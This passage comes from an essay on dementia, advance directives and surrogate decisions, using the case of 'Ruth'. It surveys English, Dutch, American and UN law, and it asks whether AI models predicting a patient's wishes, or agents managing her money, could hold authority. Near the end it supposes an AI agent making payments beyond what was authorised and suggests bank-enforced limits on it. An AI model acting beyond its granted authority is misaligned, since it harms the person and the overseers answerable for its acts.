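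The hardest clause covers what happens when Ruth objects at the time. If any objection cancels the model's authority, her consent can't bind her in the cases she signed it for. If no objection does, she could spend years under the control of software she rejects daily. A compromise could follow the asymmetry in German law. A request for low-risk treatment could cancel a predicted refusal, while a sudden wish to give away her savings would only start the agreed delay. Dworkin would think this compromise gives up precedent autonomy in the cases where it matters most. Ruth could choose his rule instead, but she should have to do so explicitly, after someone has described to her a contented woman asking for medicine.

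People also disagree about what role they want a model to have. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, the study of ACPAgent, participants imagined a model as an aid to thinking, a teaching tool, a way to defend their wishes in a dispute, or a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve. Six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they trusted to act for them. If a human had to approve the proxy's decisions, those six would have to rely on a stranger, though they might prefer that to having no one.

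### How much leeway people give

Ruth's interviewers asked what she would want, but they could also have asked how strictly she wanted others to follow her answers. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They also asked how much leeway a surrogate should have to override that choice if it was in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

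No single default suits these patients, because 39% wanted doctors to follow their instructions without exception and nearly a third wanted doctors to have flexibility. Two people may also give the same answer about dialysis but opposite answers about leeway, and a model that predicts only their answers about dialysis would miss that difference.

In 2000, Christina Puchalski and colleagues analysed two large American hospital studies. In these, 71% and 78% of patients said that if they lost capacity, they would want their family and doctor to decide about resuscitation rather than follow the patient's stated preferences. In 2009, Scott Kim and colleagues asked older Americans about taking part in dementia research. Between 55% and 67%, depending on the study described, would give a surrogate some or complete leeway, though these were mainly people willing to take part.

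None of these studies covered leeway for a computer program. People may give a daughter leeway because they expect her to notice that they are happy, or because they want to spare her guilt. Neither reason applies to a model whose data end when the person was 70.

An answer about leeway could remove much of the conflict in Ruth's case. Suppose she had told her interviewers that she wouldn't want antibiotics, but that her daughter should do whatever seemed kindest at the time. Her daughter could then agree to the antibiotics without going against what Ruth wanted at 70, and the model's prediction would be correct but would no longer settle the decision. If Ruth had said that nobody was to make exceptions, the prediction would carry more weight, although it wouldn't be a signed refusal.

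### Powers that outlast capacity

In law, a person authorised to act for someone else is called an agent. Under the traditional rule in English and American law, an agent's authority ends when the person who gave it loses mental capacity. In the English case of Drew v Nunn (1879), a man had let his wife buy goods on his credit and then became insane. The court held that her authority had ended, but made him pay the shopkeeper, who hadn't known about his illness.

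The rule is a serious problem for anyone planning for dementia, because the agent loses the power just when the person needs help. Legislatures therefore created powers of attorney that survive incapacity. Americans call them durable powers, and many states now treat a financial power as durable unless it says otherwise. England and Wales have the lasting power of attorney, which takes effect only once the Public Guardian has registered it. An attorney for health decisions can act only when the person lacks capacity, and can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it.

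Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an attorney for health and welfare must be an individual aged 18 or over. An attorney for property may also be a trust corporation. Ruth therefore couldn't appoint her model. She could appoint her daughter and write into the document that her daughter should consult the model before deciding about treatment. Her daughter would still have to act in Ruth's best interests, so she couldn't simply approve whatever the model predicted.

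### Past and present wishes in English law

Ruth appointed nobody, so in England her doctor would decide under section 4 of the Act. The standard is her best interests, but these are much more personal than comfort and survival. Under section 4(6), the doctor must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, particularly anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity. The doctor must also consider the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision if she had capacity, and any other factors she would be likely to consider.

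The section requires the doctor to consider both Ruth's remark at 70 and her request at 78, and it doesn't rank past wishes above present ones. The model's prediction could help him work out her beliefs and values. Under another provision, anyone deciding whether life-sustaining treatment is in her best interests must not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death. Since antibiotics would burden Ruth little and she is asking for them, an English doctor would very probably give them.

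Strong evidence of a person's earlier values can prevail even without a directive. Paul Briggs, a police officer, was in a minimally conscious state after a road collision. In 2016 the Court of Protection, which hears disputes about people without capacity, decided that keeping him alive with artificial feeding was not in his best interests. It relied on his family's evidence about what he would have wanted. A well-documented personal model might conceivably support such evidence. But Briggs couldn't ask for treatment, so the judge didn't have to weigh his family's evidence against a request from him.

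The position changes if Ruth has made an advance decision under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. An adult with capacity can use one to refuse a specified treatment, described in everyday language if she prefers, in case she later lacks capacity. If the decision is valid and covers the situation, section 26 gives it the same effect as a decision she makes now, with capacity. Mind, a mental health charity, explains in its summary of the Act that only refusals are binding in this way, not other statements of wishes.

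A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, be signed by the person and a witness, and state that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. Ruth's recorded remark meets none of these conditions. *Advance Decisions*, a discussion paper by Mental Capacity Law and Policy (2026), warns that a court may override views that seem clear and strongly held when people neglect the formalities.

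Even if Ruth had signed a proper refusal, her request for antibiotics could still matter. She can withdraw the refusal without putting it in writing, but only while she has capacity. However, section 25(2)(c) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also makes the refusal invalid, with no mention of capacity, if she "has done anything else clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision.

One can therefore argue that begging for treatment at 78 invalidates the refusal, since Parliament could have written the same condition into both clauses but didn't. The opposing argument is that a decision stays fixed until the person reconsiders it, and someone who can't understand her old refusal isn't reconsidering it, so a confused request leaves the refusal in force. The first reading would make it hard for people to bind themselves against their later wishes. Under the second, a happy woman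 could die without the treatment she is asking for.

The clause is easier to apply to Ruth's conversion at 74. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a former Jehovah's Witness who converts to Islam and marries a Muslim man. Even if she forgot to destroy her old written refusal of blood transfusions, her conduct could show that it was no longer her fixed decision. If Ruth had signed a refusal at 70 and then joined a church that taught its members to preserve life, her doctor could reason the same way.

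The Act also makes a refusal inapplicable if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen which the person didn't anticipate and which would have affected her decision. Ruth's happiness could be such a circumstance if she refused because she expected to be miserable. Her interviews might show what she expected.

*The living will system in mainland China* reviews other countries' laws on revocation and finds that most don't require a person to revoke in writing, but that they differ on how much capacity she needs. It recommends requiring full capacity by default, which would protect Ruth's earlier refusal and leave her later plea without legal effect.

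### A written request for euthanasia

The Dutch courts have dealt with a more extreme conflict. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease who had recently moved to a nursing home. She had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in such a home, but also that it should happen at her own request, when she thought the time was right. In the home she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes that it wasn't time yet. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When she moved during the procedure, her relatives held her while the doctor finished.

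Dutch law lets a doctor act on an earlier written request for euthanasia from someone who can no longer express their wishes. Gloeckler and colleagues list the usual conditions, which still apply: a voluntary and well-considered request, unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, no reasonable alternative, and a second opinion from an independent doctor. Prosecutors charged a doctor who had acted on such a request, but a court in The Hague found in 2019 that she had met the conditions. In separate proceedings, a disciplinary tribunal gave her a warning, partly because it thought the written request was unclear.

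In April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the criminal court's decision and set aside the tribunal's. It ruled that a written request must cover the situation in which advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express her will. Doctors may consider what she meant by the document, not only its literal wording. If she can no longer understand the question, they don't have to ask her to confirm the request, and they may sedate her beforehand if they expect agitation. But a doctor must not proceed if her behaviour or remarks show that her condition isn't the one she had in mind.

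This ruling comes closer to Dworkin's view than English law does, because it allows an earlier request to justify ending the life of a patient who now sometimes says "not yet". But it doesn't oblige doctors to act on such a request, and it permits them to do so only if the patient is suffering now. Ruth enjoys her days, so Dutch doctors couldn't lawfully give her euthanasia even if she had requested it in writing at 70. A different Dutch law covers refusing antibiotics, and it makes written refusals binding unless a doctor has well-founded reasons to depart from them. Under either law, a prediction of what the patient would want can't replace a written document.

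### Will and preferences in the UN convention

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. States must give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Any measures concerning legal capacity must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences", be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, and apply for the shortest time possible.

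The committee that monitors the convention interpreted this article in General Comment No. 1, published in 2014. It rejected the use of mental capacity assessments to deny people legal capacity, and called on states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. It also said that if serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on their view of her best interests.

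For Ruth, this seems to mean giving her the antibiotics, since she asks for them twice an hour and nobody needs to interpret her will. A personal model would have a role only if she could no longer communicate, when its prediction might be one source for the best interpretation. But the phrase "will and preferences" doesn't specify whether earlier or current wishes count. Gergel and Owen ask how anyone can respect both the patient who signs a directive when well and the same patient who refuses treatment when manic. Someone might likewise say that Ruth's settled conviction at 70 is her will and that her current request is only a preference.

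The General Comment doesn't resolve this. It supports advance planning and says that the person should decide when her directive takes effect, without any test of capacity. P could therefore choose his warning signs as the trigger. But the committee also wants to abolish involuntary treatment, which is what he would be requesting. Gergel and colleagues regard their survey as evidence against the committee's view that such treatment always violates human rights.

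The committee's comments are influential but don't bind states. When the Netherlands ratified the convention, it declared that it understands Article 12 to allow substitute decisions as a last resort, with safeguards. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it.

### Whether an AI system can hold authority

As of October 2026, no jurisdiction is known to let an AI system hold legal authority over a person who lacks capacity, or to give its predictions of that person's wishes special weight as evidence. English law excludes AI systems from acting as health attorneys because it requires an attorney to be an individual. Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal to give an "autonomy algorithm" the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate,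 ahead of their relatives.

An English judge considering Ruth's beliefs and values could in principle look at a model's prediction as evidence, just as he could read her letters, even though the model has no legal personality. He would want to know how the developers tested the model and whether it could show the passages behind its answer. In August 2025 an American rules committee published a draft rule for federal courts that would hold machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony. That standard would be hard to meet with a model that nobody had tested on people with dementia.

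Some courts also require very specific evidence before they let a conscious patient die. Robert Wendland was severely brain-damaged but conscious after a truck accident, and his wife wanted to stop his tube feeding. His family testified that he had said he wouldn't want to live like a vegetable. In 2001 the California Supreme Court held that these remarks weren't clear and convincing evidence of what he would want in his actual condition. Ruth's remark about following an argument is no more specific. A model could restate it as a firm refusal of antibiotics, but the added detail wouldn't have come from her.

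The models discussed so far only make predictions, which do nothing until a human acts on them. An AI agent that pays bills, moves money or cancels appointments needs permission to do so. Legal systems generally treat such software as a tool and attribute what it does to the person or company using it. If Ruth set up an agent at 70 to manage her accounts, it would be acting on her authority, and that authority would be in doubt once she lost capacity. The software wouldn't stop by itself, and her bank might go on accepting its payments for years if nobody told the bank she was ill.

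A lasting power of attorney would let her daughter take over the accounts and decide whether to keep using the software. The daughter would be answerable for its mistakes, so she would need to be able to see what it did and to limit it. The software might go beyond what she had authorised, so she could ask the bank to enforce the limits, for example by letting the software pay only the care home and the electricity company, up to a fixed amount each month.
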